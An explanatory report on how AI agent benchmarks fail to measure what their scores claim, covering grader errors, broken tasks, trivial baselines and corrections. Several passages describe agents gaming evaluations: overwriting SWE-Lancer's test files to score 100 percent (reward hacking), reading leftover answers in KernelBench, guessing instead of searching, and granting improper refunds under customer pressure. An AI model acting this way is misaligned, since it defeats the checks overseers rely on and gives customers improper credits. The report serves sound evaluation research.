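# Validity of AI agent benchmarks: what scores measure, how they fail, and how changing environments help

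## What does it mean for an agent benchmark to be valid?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, for example by opening web pages, calling tools or running code. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a final check of whether the agent passed. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in open-source software. In WebArena they carry out everyday tasks on mock websites, and in τ-bench they serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The main result is usually a single percentage, which developers and customers read as a measure of how well a system can program or use the web. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports that reading.

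### One task, taken apart

Suppose a benchmark contains a mock online shop. A test customer has three open orders, and the agent is told to change the delivery address on order 1047 to 18 Mill Lane. The environment is the shop's pages and the database that holds the orders. The scaffold (some papers say "harness") is the software around the model. It shows the model the current page, carries out the click or keystroke the model chooses, and repeats this with the resulting page until the model stops or reaches a limit. The grader, here a short program, then looks up order 1047 in the database and records a pass if the address matches the expected one.

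The benchmark has a few hundred tasks of this kind, and the success rate is the share on which the grader records a pass. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure common for τ-bench, pass^k, which is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k attempts. For a task with c passes in n runs, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. An agent that gets the address right in four runs out of five scores 0.8 on that task under the ordinary average and 0 under pass^5. A company that checks every change by hand might care about the ordinary average, while one that leaves the agent unsupervised needs something closer to pass^5.

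### From a recorded pass to a useful ability

Several inferences separate a "pass" in a log file from the belief that an agent can handle address changes for real customers. Kirgis and colleagues describe a chain from score to capability and from capability to real-world utility. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split the step from score to capability in two. The combined chain infers from a recorded pass that the agent completed the task, from the completed task that it has the ability, and from the ability that people can use it outside the benchmark. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and the errors can overstate or understate what the agent can do.

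If the grader only searches the customer's records for the text "18 Mill Lane", an agent can pass by saving the address in the customer's address book without changing the order. If the grader checks only order 1047, an agent that redirects all three orders also passes. An agent that types "18 Mill Ln" may fail, even though the shop accepts the abbreviation and the parcel would arrive.

An agent can also complete a task without much ability. For example, if nobody reset the shop after the previous run, the order form may open with the new address already filled in, so the agent only has to press "save". Or a developer who knows this shop may have written the location of the order settings into the scaffold's prompt. An agent that can change an address can just as easily fail, for instance because the server drops the session halfway through.

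Agents in real use also meet conditions that a mock shop may lack, such as a cookie banner that covers the button, a menu that was renamed this month, or a customer who asks to have the parcel sent "to my mum's instead". A benchmark score can therefore miss differences that matter in real use. Kirgis and colleagues measured one on the airline tasks of τ-bench. They took 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to company policy, and used a language model to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and both models are old. Still, an airline choosing between them on pass^5 alone would have missed the difference.

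Doubts about each link in the chain accumulate. The share of recorded passes for which the whole chain holds is the product of three shares: passes that are real completions, those of them achieved through the ability in question, and those of these in which the ability carries over. If each share is 90 percent, the whole chain holds for 73 percent of passes. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes a similar product for three stages of evaluation: generating tasks, simulating users and judging results. Losses of 30, 20 and 25 percent would leave at most 42 percent of the "valid signal". Caban offers this only as a heuristic, which seems right, since there is no scale for measuring validity as a fraction and the multiplication assumes that the losses are independent. Some errors also lower the benchmark score instead of inflating it. A benchmark with many false passes and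 false fails can show a plausible average because the errors offset each other.

### Validity in psychological testing

Psychologists met the same problem decades earlier, with tests of anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as a postulated attribute that is assumed to show up in test performance. The ability to manage orders on a website is a construct. Nobody can observe it directly, and no single outside measure can establish which agents have it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else.

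They wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Scores from the mock shop might support the conclusion that agent A handles web forms better than agent B, but not that A is ready for customers. They also warned that when a prediction fails, any of the assumptions behind it may be wrong. If an agent with a high score does badly in a real shop, the grader may have been lenient or the tasks accidentally easy. Or these systems may have no general ability to use websites, only skills tied to particular sites. More runs in the same mock shop would not show which explanation is right.

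Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, sorted threats to validity into two groups. The first is construct underrepresentation, which means the test is too narrow. For example, a suite full of address changes with no returns or refunds is a poor basis for claims about managing orders. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, which means scores rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the construct. The dropped session is an example of irrelevant difficulty, and the pre-filled form is an example of irrelevant easiness. Messick's example of easiness is a reading test whose passage some candidates already know well. This is close to what AI researchers call contamination, in which a model is exposed to benchmark tasks or answers before or during the test.

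Different kinds of evidence can support the claim that a score means what people take it to mean. Content evidence shows that the tasks are a fair sample of the domain. Caban asks, for instance, whether a benchmark of "tool use" samples the full range of tool use or only the part that a program can score easily. Criterion evidence compares scores with an outside measure, such as the share of real customers' requests that the same agents resolve. Cronbach and Meehl call this concurrent validity if both measurements are taken at the same time and predictive validity if the outside one comes later.

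Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same ability, and discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explained that testers need both because scores depend on the method of testing as well as the trait. They reanalysed an old test of social intelligence in which three subtests, each in a different format, correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. The same subtests correlated at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 with subtests of mental alertness in matching formats. Scores depended at least as much on the format as on anything specifically social. An agent benchmark would have the same problem if scores in the mock shop correlated more strongly with scores on spreadsheet tasks run through the same scaffold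 than with scores on another test of online shopping.

Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching people take the test, because a low score means something different if they misread the questions. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators should read the logs of what an agent did, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show this.

The distinction between internal and external validity comes from the study of experiments. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) define internal validity as whether the treatment made a difference in this specific instance, and external validity as the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalises. Kirgis and colleagues adapt both terms to benchmarks, using internal validity for the step from score to capability and external validity for the step from capability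 to real-world use. Campbell and Stanley's definitions fit benchmarks best when an evaluator swaps one model for another, keeps everything else fixed, and asks whether the swap caused the change in score.

Campbell and Stanley observed that features which strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other, and this problem is acute for agent benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to freeze the environment at release and avoid live websites, which keep changing. A frozen shopping site gives every agent the same test, but it doesn't show how any of them would cope with a redesign. Environments that vary under a program's control are an attempt to provide both comparability and variety.

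### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues reviewed 17 widely used agent benchmarks and reduced the step from score to capability to two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the target ability. Outcome validity holds when the grader records a pass if, and only if, the agent completed the task. Write A for having the ability, C for completing the task and R for a recorded pass:

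- task validity: A ⇔ C
- outcome validity: C ⇔ R

If both hold, A ⇔ R, so a pass is recorded exactly when the agent has the ability. Each double arrow can fail in two directions. If an agent can complete the task without the ability, the task has a shortcut. If an agent with the ability has no way to complete it, the task is impossible. A grader gives a false pass when it passes an agent that didn't complete the task, and a false fail when it fails one that did. No benchmark strictly meets these conditions, because agents behave partly at random and even a capable one will sometimes slip. In practice, they are a demanding standard for designing tasks and graders. Of ten benchmarks that the group assessed in detail, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

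Their most striking case is τ-bench. Some of its airline tasks contain a request that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The mock shop would have the same flaw if it included a request to change the address on an order that had already shipped, which the agent must refuse. An agent that did nothing would pass because the database would already be in the correct final state.

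Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure of task validity, since the idle agent has no knowledge of ticketing rules. But that label depends on how the task is written. If the task is to leave the shipped order alone, the idle agent completed it without the ability being tested. If the task is to tell the customer that the change is impossible and why, the agent did not complete it, and the grader issued a false pass. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by the same group, traces the result to how τ-bench matches text and database states. A developer can repair such a benchmark by rewriting the task or by checking the agent's reply.

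Neither condition touches external validity. A shop could satisfy both perfectly and still be a poor guide to any other shop.

### What multiple-choice tests avoid

Multiple-choice tests have validity problems, such as lucky guesses, but scoring is rarely one of them, because a program only has to compare the chosen letter with the key. An agent changes its environment, so someone has to decide in advance which changes count as success. In the mock shop, an agent might change the address on an order by editing the order page, by changing the default address and applying it to the open order, or by asking the shop's support chat to do it. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise that graders comparing states should accept every state that success could produce, and should also check the parts of the database that should not have changed.

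Changes to the environment create a second difficulty, because what one run leaves behind can affect the next. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could pick them up by reading beyond its own bounds. Simulated environments also go out of date sooner than printed exams. For some tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use, the grader located a date field by a label in the page's code. The website later removed that label, so the grader counted correct actions as failures.

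The largest difference from a written exam is that an agent with access to files can sometimes alter the test itself. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its test files where an agent could overwrite them, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100 percent without resolving any tasks. Such exploits are called reward hacking, and they become more likely as agents gain skill and wider permissions.

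### Why the claim has to come first

Whether a feature of a benchmark is a defect depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Suppose the shop benchmark stops every run at 20,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and by which providers charge. An agent that needs 25,000 because the order pages are long fails the address task. This failure is misleading if someone takes it as evidence that the model cannot change an address on a website, and the limit is then a problem of internal validity. If the conclusion is only about this model in this scaffold with 20,000 tokens, the result is accurate, and whether it holds for a customer who would pay for more tokens is a question of external validity. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about cybersecurity tests, and concede that the boundary between the two kinds of validity is "occasionally fluid".

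Psychologists had reached this conclusion for human tests. Messick wrote that heavy reading demands spoil a test of subject knowledge but belong in a test meant to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge. Campbell and Fiske likewise held that what counts as trait and what counts as method depends on the test constructor's intent. In the mock shop, the cookie banner is a nuisance to an evaluator who wants to study planning, but part of the construct to one who wants to know whether the agent can shop on the open web. If the banner causes a run to fail, the benchmark has worked for the second evaluator but not for the first.

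Developers therefore need to state what they claim a score shows before anyone can check that claim. They also need to report the scaffold, the limits and the number of attempts behind the score. Readers who see only a model's name and a percentage will tend to assume the broadest claim, although the evaluator tested only one configuration under one budget.

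## How often do graders give the wrong verdict?

Graders give both false passes and false fails, so a score can mislead even when the developer has stated exactly what it should show. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, though rarely on the same benchmark. In an audit of web and desktop agents, 15 percent of recorded fails were wrong. When another group added tests to SWE-bench Verified, 20 percent of the solutions recorded as passes failed the new tests.

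### What graders check

Code benchmarks mostly use unit tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. SWE-bench takes its problems from resolved GitHub issues. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One group failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and the other passed both before and after it and should still pass. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that developers wrote these tests to verify one particular fix, known as the gold patch, not to separate every correct patch from every incorrect one. A wrong patch can pass because no test covers the case it breaks, and a correct patch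 can fail because it names a function differently than the tests expect.

Tasks in web benchmarks often require the agent to find a piece of information, and a program compares its reply with a stored answer. If the stored answer is "40 pounds", a program that requires an exact match rejects "£40.00". One that only searches the reply for the stored answer accepts "not 40 pounds" or a list of every possible price. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in string matching made WebArena overstate agents' performance by 5.2 percent. Graders that compare web addresses can also fail an agent that reached the right product through a different link.

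If the task is to change something, the grader can inspect the final state. *WebArena* (2023) describes doing this with database queries, calls to the website's programming interface, and scripts that read one element of a page. The agent's phrasing then doesn't affect the verdict, but the check can still reject a valid end state or, as in the mock shop, miss changes to the wrong orders.

A grader can also check a log of the run. WebArena Verified, a 2025 revision of WebArena, can look for a specific network request from the browser, such as the one that submits a form. An agent that changes the address through the shop's programming interface never sends that request, so it would fail even though it did the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares agents that use the browser with agents that use programming interfaces, and had to convert such checks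 into another form to make the comparison fair.

Finally, a language model can act as judge. It can recognise that "18 Mill Ln" and "18 Mill Lane" are the same address, so it is useful for grading open-ended replies, but its errors are harder to predict. WebArena used GPT-4 to judge some answers, and *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that WebArena's model judge got simple arithmetic wrong, such as whether 45 + 8 equals 63.

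### An audit of 150 recorded fails

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 public runs that graders had marked as fails. They started with 158 runs and used eight to calibrate their labelling rules. Of the 158, 98 were web runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection made for testing automatic graders, and 60 were desktop runs from OSWorld-Verified. They chose the web runs with a random but repeatable procedure that spread them across different agents. The desktop runs came from three agents, 20 from each, and covered a range of applications.

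GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, without access to the other's labels. They had four options: the agent really failed, the agent succeeded and the grader was wrong, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. For real failures they also named a cause. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, made up of the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause and 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label stood, and if not, a majority vote decided. Dong and colleagues kept the models' shared label for the remaining 46 runs.

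| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Fails audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
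| AssistantBench | Answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 10.7 percent of the fails were false fails and 4.7 percent came from broken tasks, so 15.3 percent of the fails were wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.4 to 22.0 percent. The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. By the same method, the interval is 0 to about 14 percent for WorkArena's 0 of 24 and about 10 to 42 percent for WebArena's 5 of 23.

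The benchmarks differ more clearly in the kind of error. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but answer matching rejected the list. On AssistantBench, an agent met a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated visitors out. OSWorld's state checks missed eight valid solutions, and one of its tasks required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena's tasks involve setting specific fields in business records, which may leave less room for correct results that the developers did not foresee.

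The labels themselves are open to dispute. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two models had a kappa of 0.71 on the verdicts. On the 104 runs that people labelled, the two human groups had a kappa of 0.59 with each other but only 0.19 to 0.32 with the models. Claude judged 7.7 percent of the fails on those runs to be wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2 percent to be wrong. The sample included every run on which the models disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably better. Still, the choice of labeller changes the estimate about as much as sampling error does.

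The audit covered only runs recorded as fails, so it cannot show how often graders pass runs that should fail, or whether these benchmarks understate or overstate agents' performance on balance.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026) checked the rate of false fails in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance, and people reviewed every recorded fail. Of the 468 fails, 47 (10 percent) were actually successes. This rate is close to the overall figure from Dong and colleagues and about half their figure for WebArena, but that difference could be due to chance because their WebArena sample was only 23. Depending on the setting, the grader had missed between 16 and 25 percent of the successes counted after the review.

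Some of these reversals depend on what counts as completing a task. Zhu and colleagues treat ignoring a stated answer format as a real failure, whereas Gan and colleagues reversed fails that were due only to formatting. The more lenient rule seems fairer for WebArena, since *WebChoreArena* (2025) found WebArena's expectations about format vague.

### Wrong patches that pass

For code, researchers have mostly checked whether passing solutions are correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of patches from SWE-bench. In the first, a manual analysis of 251 patches by an early GPT-4 agent, 12.75 percent were incorrect but passed. The second covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that a flaw in how SWE-bench validates patches allowed incorrect ones to pass. On average, these made up 7.8 percent of passing patches.

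Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write additional tests and ran them on both the gold patch and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers examined each case where the results differed. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in either of its two inputs. The original test only covered values missing from both, so a patch that crashed when only one input was incomplete still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, *UTBoost* found 26 tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tests were wrong.

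They also found false passes caused by a parsing error rather than weak tests. SWE-bench reads the outcome of each test from a text log, and its parser misread test names that ran over two lines. After repairing the parser, they found another 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified. The corrections changed the rank of 24.4 percent of the entries on the Verified leaderboard, and of 40.9 percent on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks.

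A later team with the same lead author, Yu, Cao and colleagues, searched more aggressively. They first generated tests for lines that the gold patch affects but the original tests never run. Then they asked a language model to alter the gold patch so that it contained a subtle fault but still passed the tests. Three models voted on whether each altered version was relevant to the issue and whether it was equivalent to the gold patch. If a faulty version passed, the team generated a test to reject it. If an equivalent version failed, they loosened the test responsible.

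Researchers strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8 percent) failed. The agents' average success rate fell by 14.6 percentage points. The top agent fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and dropped to fifth place, while the runner-up lost 12 points and moved into first.

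A patch that fails an added test isn't necessarily wrong, though. In the team's example, an issue in the web framework Django asks developers to pass a database password in a new way. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and 25 patches without the conversion pass the original test but fail a new one that uses a number as the password. The team's summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that are numbers, so although these patches are less robust than the gold patch, it is debatable whether they fail to resolve the issue. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the team inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation, found 53 whose new tests were tied to particular behaviour of the gold patch, and revised or removed those tests. For SWE-bench Verified, the share of passes that are false is plausibly between the 8 percent from the study of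 three systems and this 20 percent, and it will differ between agents.

### Correct patches that fail

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove bad tests from SWE-bench. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. For this audit, OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times on every problem in SWE-bench Verified and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team checked every fault they reported.

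Of the 138 problems, 59.4 percent had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5 percent, the tests required implementation details that the agent had no way of knowing. For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features beyond those in the description. One description mentions one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix that resolved three. The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

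Flawed tests are one reason a model fails inconsistently, so the sample contains a higher proportion of them than the whole benchmark, and the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to all 500 tasks. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. This is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. An agent that solved everything except these 82 tasks would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure improvement. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can help them pass tests that nobody could satisfy from the description alone.

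OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which the company then reviewed in two ways. In one, investigator agents with access to the code tested each task repeatedly and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of all 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI summarises the share as about 30 percent. Nobody closely reviewed the other 445 tasks, so more may be broken.

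The tasks counted as "broken" here are not only those whose tests reject correct patches. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the fault engineers named most often was a test too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Without those tasks, about 25 percent of the benchmark still counts as broken. This is near the top of the range in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the LessWrong forum whose author audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

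The top-scoring model passed 80.3 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or about 587. The engineers had flagged all but 482 tasks as broken, so at least 105 of those passes were on flagged tasks. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the model must also have met some requirements that the description omitted or misstated, either by guessing correctly or by remembering the solution.

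### Correcting a score

Error rates like these allow a rough correction. Let s be the recorded success rate, a the share of recorded fails that are really successes, and b the share of recorded fails that are due to broken tasks. If the broken tasks are dropped from the count, the corrected rate is

(s + a(1 − s)) / (1 − b(1 − s)).

Suppose an agent has a recorded success rate of 40 percent and the overall shares from Dong and colleagues apply. Out of 100 tasks, it has 60 recorded fails, of which 6.42 are actually successes and 2.82 belong to broken tasks. Counting those successes and excluding the broken tasks gives a corrected rate of 46.42 / 97.18, or about 47.8 percent. Using the ends of the confidence intervals for a and b gives a range of about 45 to 53 percent.

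This rate still includes false passes. If 20 percent of the agent's 40 passes were false, as the strengthened tests suggest for code, the numerator would fall by 8 and the corrected rate would be 39.5 percent. The recorded score would then be almost right, even though about 17 of its 100 verdicts were unsound. The formula also assumes that the agent passed no broken tasks, which was clearly untrue on SWE-bench Pro.

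The share of fails that are false also depends on how good the agent is. If a grader rejects one real success in ten and makes no other mistakes, an agent that really completes 20 of 100 tasks has 2 false fails among 82 recorded fails, or 2.4 percent. An agent that really completes 80 has 8 among 28, or 29 percent. The audit's 10.7 percent therefore shouldn't be applied to a much stronger agent, whose score probably needs a larger correction.

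Comparisons between agents can survive a poor grader if it treats them alike. Let T be the true success rate, u the share of completed tasks that the grader fails, and v the share of uncompleted tasks that it passes. The recorded rate is

R = T(1 − u) + (1 − T)v.

If the grader's two error rates, u and v, are the same for agents A and B, the gap between their recorded scores is (T_A − T_B)(1 − u − v), where T is each agent's true success rate. Grader errors shrink the gap, but the agents stay in the correct order as long as u + v is below 1.

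When a grader makes more errors on some agents than on others, a weaker agent can outscore a stronger one. In an invented example, agent A completes 60 of 100 tasks but replies in long sentences, so string matching rejects 12 of its successes. The grader also passes one of its 40 failures, so it scores 49. Agent B completes only 52 tasks, but its replies are short and string matching rejects only 3 of its successes. It also often stops halfway through a task in a state that a lax check accepts, which adds 5 false passes. Agent B therefore scores 54, five points more than agent A, despite completing eight fewer tasks.

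In the audit by Gan and colleagues, the grader passed GPT-5.5 on 49 tasks both with and without written guidance when the limit was 15 steps. Human reviewers counted 61 passes with guidance and 58 without. Raising the limit to 25 steps without guidance appeared to reduce passes from 49 to 43, but the reviewed counts were 58 and 57. Each setting had only one run per task, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of the guidance or the step limit. However, the grader's errors were large enough to create or hide differences of the size that developers report.

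### Repairing graders

One approach is to fix the tasks and graders by hand, though problems remain. The WebArena Verified team audited the original tasks and reference answers, replaced the graders with programs that always give the same verdict on the same run, and put the data under version control, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). The new graders compare final replies and recorded interactions with criteria for each task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* uses the revised instructions and still labels 42 of 623 tasks (6.7 percent) as bad or impossible. *Web$hell* (2026) leaves out 23 of the 812 tasks because they need a copy of Wikipedia that was no longer available for download.

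Stronger tests reduce false passes but can introduce false fails, so developers need to try them on correct patches as well as incorrect ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) does this. Two language models look for incorrect patches that pass the tests, and confirm each suspected one by finding an input on which it misbehaves. That input becomes a new test, which is kept only if the gold patch and every patch not labelled as wrong still pass it. This safeguard depends on accurate labels, and some labels were disputed. When two of the researchers checked 15 patches that the models had called wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

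Model judges need calibration against people. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which a judge that inspected the whole run agreed with experts about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for a judge given a simple prompt. In their own audit, which focused on difficult runs, models and people agreed 76 to 82 percent of the time. A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it receives. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude identified 6 instead of 10.

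If people label a random sample of runs that includes both passes and fails, they can estimate u and v for the judge and solve the earlier equation for the true rate, T = (R − v) / (1 − u − v). For example, if a judge rejects 10 percent of real successes, accepts 5 percent of failures, and passes 50 percent of all runs, the true rate is about 53 percent. The estimate holds only for agents on which the judge has those error rates, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. It also fails if an agent learns to exploit the judge.

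Several groups now automate the search for faulty tasks. COBA, the auditing tool in *AgentSuite*, looks for mismatches between a task's user request, tools and environment, expected answer, and scoring rules. It combines fixed rules with review by a language model, and its developers report that its findings closely match those of expert reviewers. BenchGuard, the tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), cross-checks the instruction, reference solution, grading script, and environment configuration, and can also use records of agents' attempts as evidence. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applies an automated audit to 168 benchmarks without adapting it to each.

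Automated audit tools are most likely to catch contradictions, such as a test that requires a function name missing from the instructions. They are more likely to miss a test that checks too little, because it doesn't contradict the instructions. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro fits this pattern, since engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1 percent. An automated audit alone might therefore remove many of a benchmark's false fails but leave most of its false passes.

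## Can a score change for reasons other than the ability being tested?

Even with a perfect grader and no cheating, a score can mislead if agents can pass the tasks without the target ability or fail them despite having it. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing outscored one built on GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 45 percent on those tasks and 79 percent after researchers repaired them. On a benchmark of live websites, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another.

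### Passing by doing nothing

In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent gets the airline's written policy and tools for reading and changing a booking database, and it talks to a customer played by a language model. Some tasks require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues report that these make up 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent that does nothing would therefore score higher on the airline tasks than the GPT-4o agent, which passed 35 percent.

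Some newer models also scored below the idle agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared models on nine benchmarks, using a single general-purpose scaffold for the airline tasks. An earlier version (2025) lists airline scores of 54 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 30 percent for GPT-5 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1.

Later versions of the benchmark added ways to close this gap. *τ²-Bench* (2025) separated checks of the database from checks of what the agent told the customer and which actions it took, so a task can now require more than an untouched database. The company Sierra released a further version in March 2026. According to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, this version corrected wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the scoring criteria, partly in response to outside audits.

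An agent that does nothing still passes many tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 146 airline and banking tasks. On 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and 23 of these have no other check that counts toward the score, so the idle agent got full marks on them. The tested version probably included the airline repairs, because the banking tasks first appeared in Sierra's 2026 release. If the airline set still has about 50 tasks, the idle agent would score around 46 percent on it, which is higher than on the original.

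Correcting the answer key doesn't remove this shortcut and can even extend it to more tasks. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, revised τ-bench by hand and published the result as τ-bench Verified. One original task expected the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the booking has changed. The customer didn't want a change, so the corrected solution only looks up the booking, and an agent that does nothing now passes. Another correction had the opposite effect, because the original key expected no action and the new one requires the agent to cancel the reservation.

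Besides checking the agent's reply, developers could pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then fail every pair. In the mock shop, one order would have shipped and the other would still be in the warehouse.

### Trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is an agent that is certain to lack the ability being tested. Evaluators run it on the same tasks and with the same grader as every other agent, and any points it earns can be earned without that ability. Zhu and colleagues ask developers to report such baselines, but found none for SWE-Lancer, the database benchmark BIRD or the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.

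The simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing. It works well for checking code benchmarks, where the tests should fail until somebody fixes the bug. Zhang and colleagues submitted an empty patch for 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It failed consistently on 138, and the results for the other two varied between repeated runs. But failing an idle agent is only a minimum requirement for a benchmark. On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the idle agent failed but at least one slightly wrong run passed, such as one that skipped a required step.

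Another baseline agent guesses by printing the whole database and changing nothing. It passes the 2 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks where an agent passes if its reply contains a certain piece of text from the database, and it scores 40 percent on the airline tasks overall. Guessing can also help ordinary agents. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues saw some agents raise their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search.

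A baseline can also leave out an input that the task is supposed to require, for example by running a web agent without a browser. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 643 tasks of WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 live websites, and judged that about 15 percent needed little use of the web. One task was to find the world record in the men's 100 metres. Running each model without a browser would show how many tasks it can answer from memory, and the number would probably differ between models.

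How to subtract a baseline depends on what it does. Suppose an agent can really do a share K of the tasks and guesses on the rest, with a success rate of g. Its recorded rate is R = K + (1 − K)g, so

K = (R − g) / (1 − g).

If guessing earns 20 percent and an agent scores 60 percent, the corrected rate is 50 percent.

This formula doesn't work as well for the idle agent on τ-bench. The idle agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27, so the formula gives Opus 8 of the remaining 31 tasks, or 26 percent. But that assumes Opus passed all 19 tasks that the idle agent passed, and an active agent can fail those by granting a forbidden request. If Opus passed only 10 of them, it passed 17 of the other 31, or 55 percent. For GPT-5, which passed 15 tasks, the formula gives −13 percent, which is impossible for a share of tasks. Reporting two rates is better, one for tasks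 that require changing the database and one for tasks that require leaving it alone. The second group is still useful for catching agents that give in to customers, but passing those tasks is weak evidence that an agent understands the policy.

### When a capable agent fails

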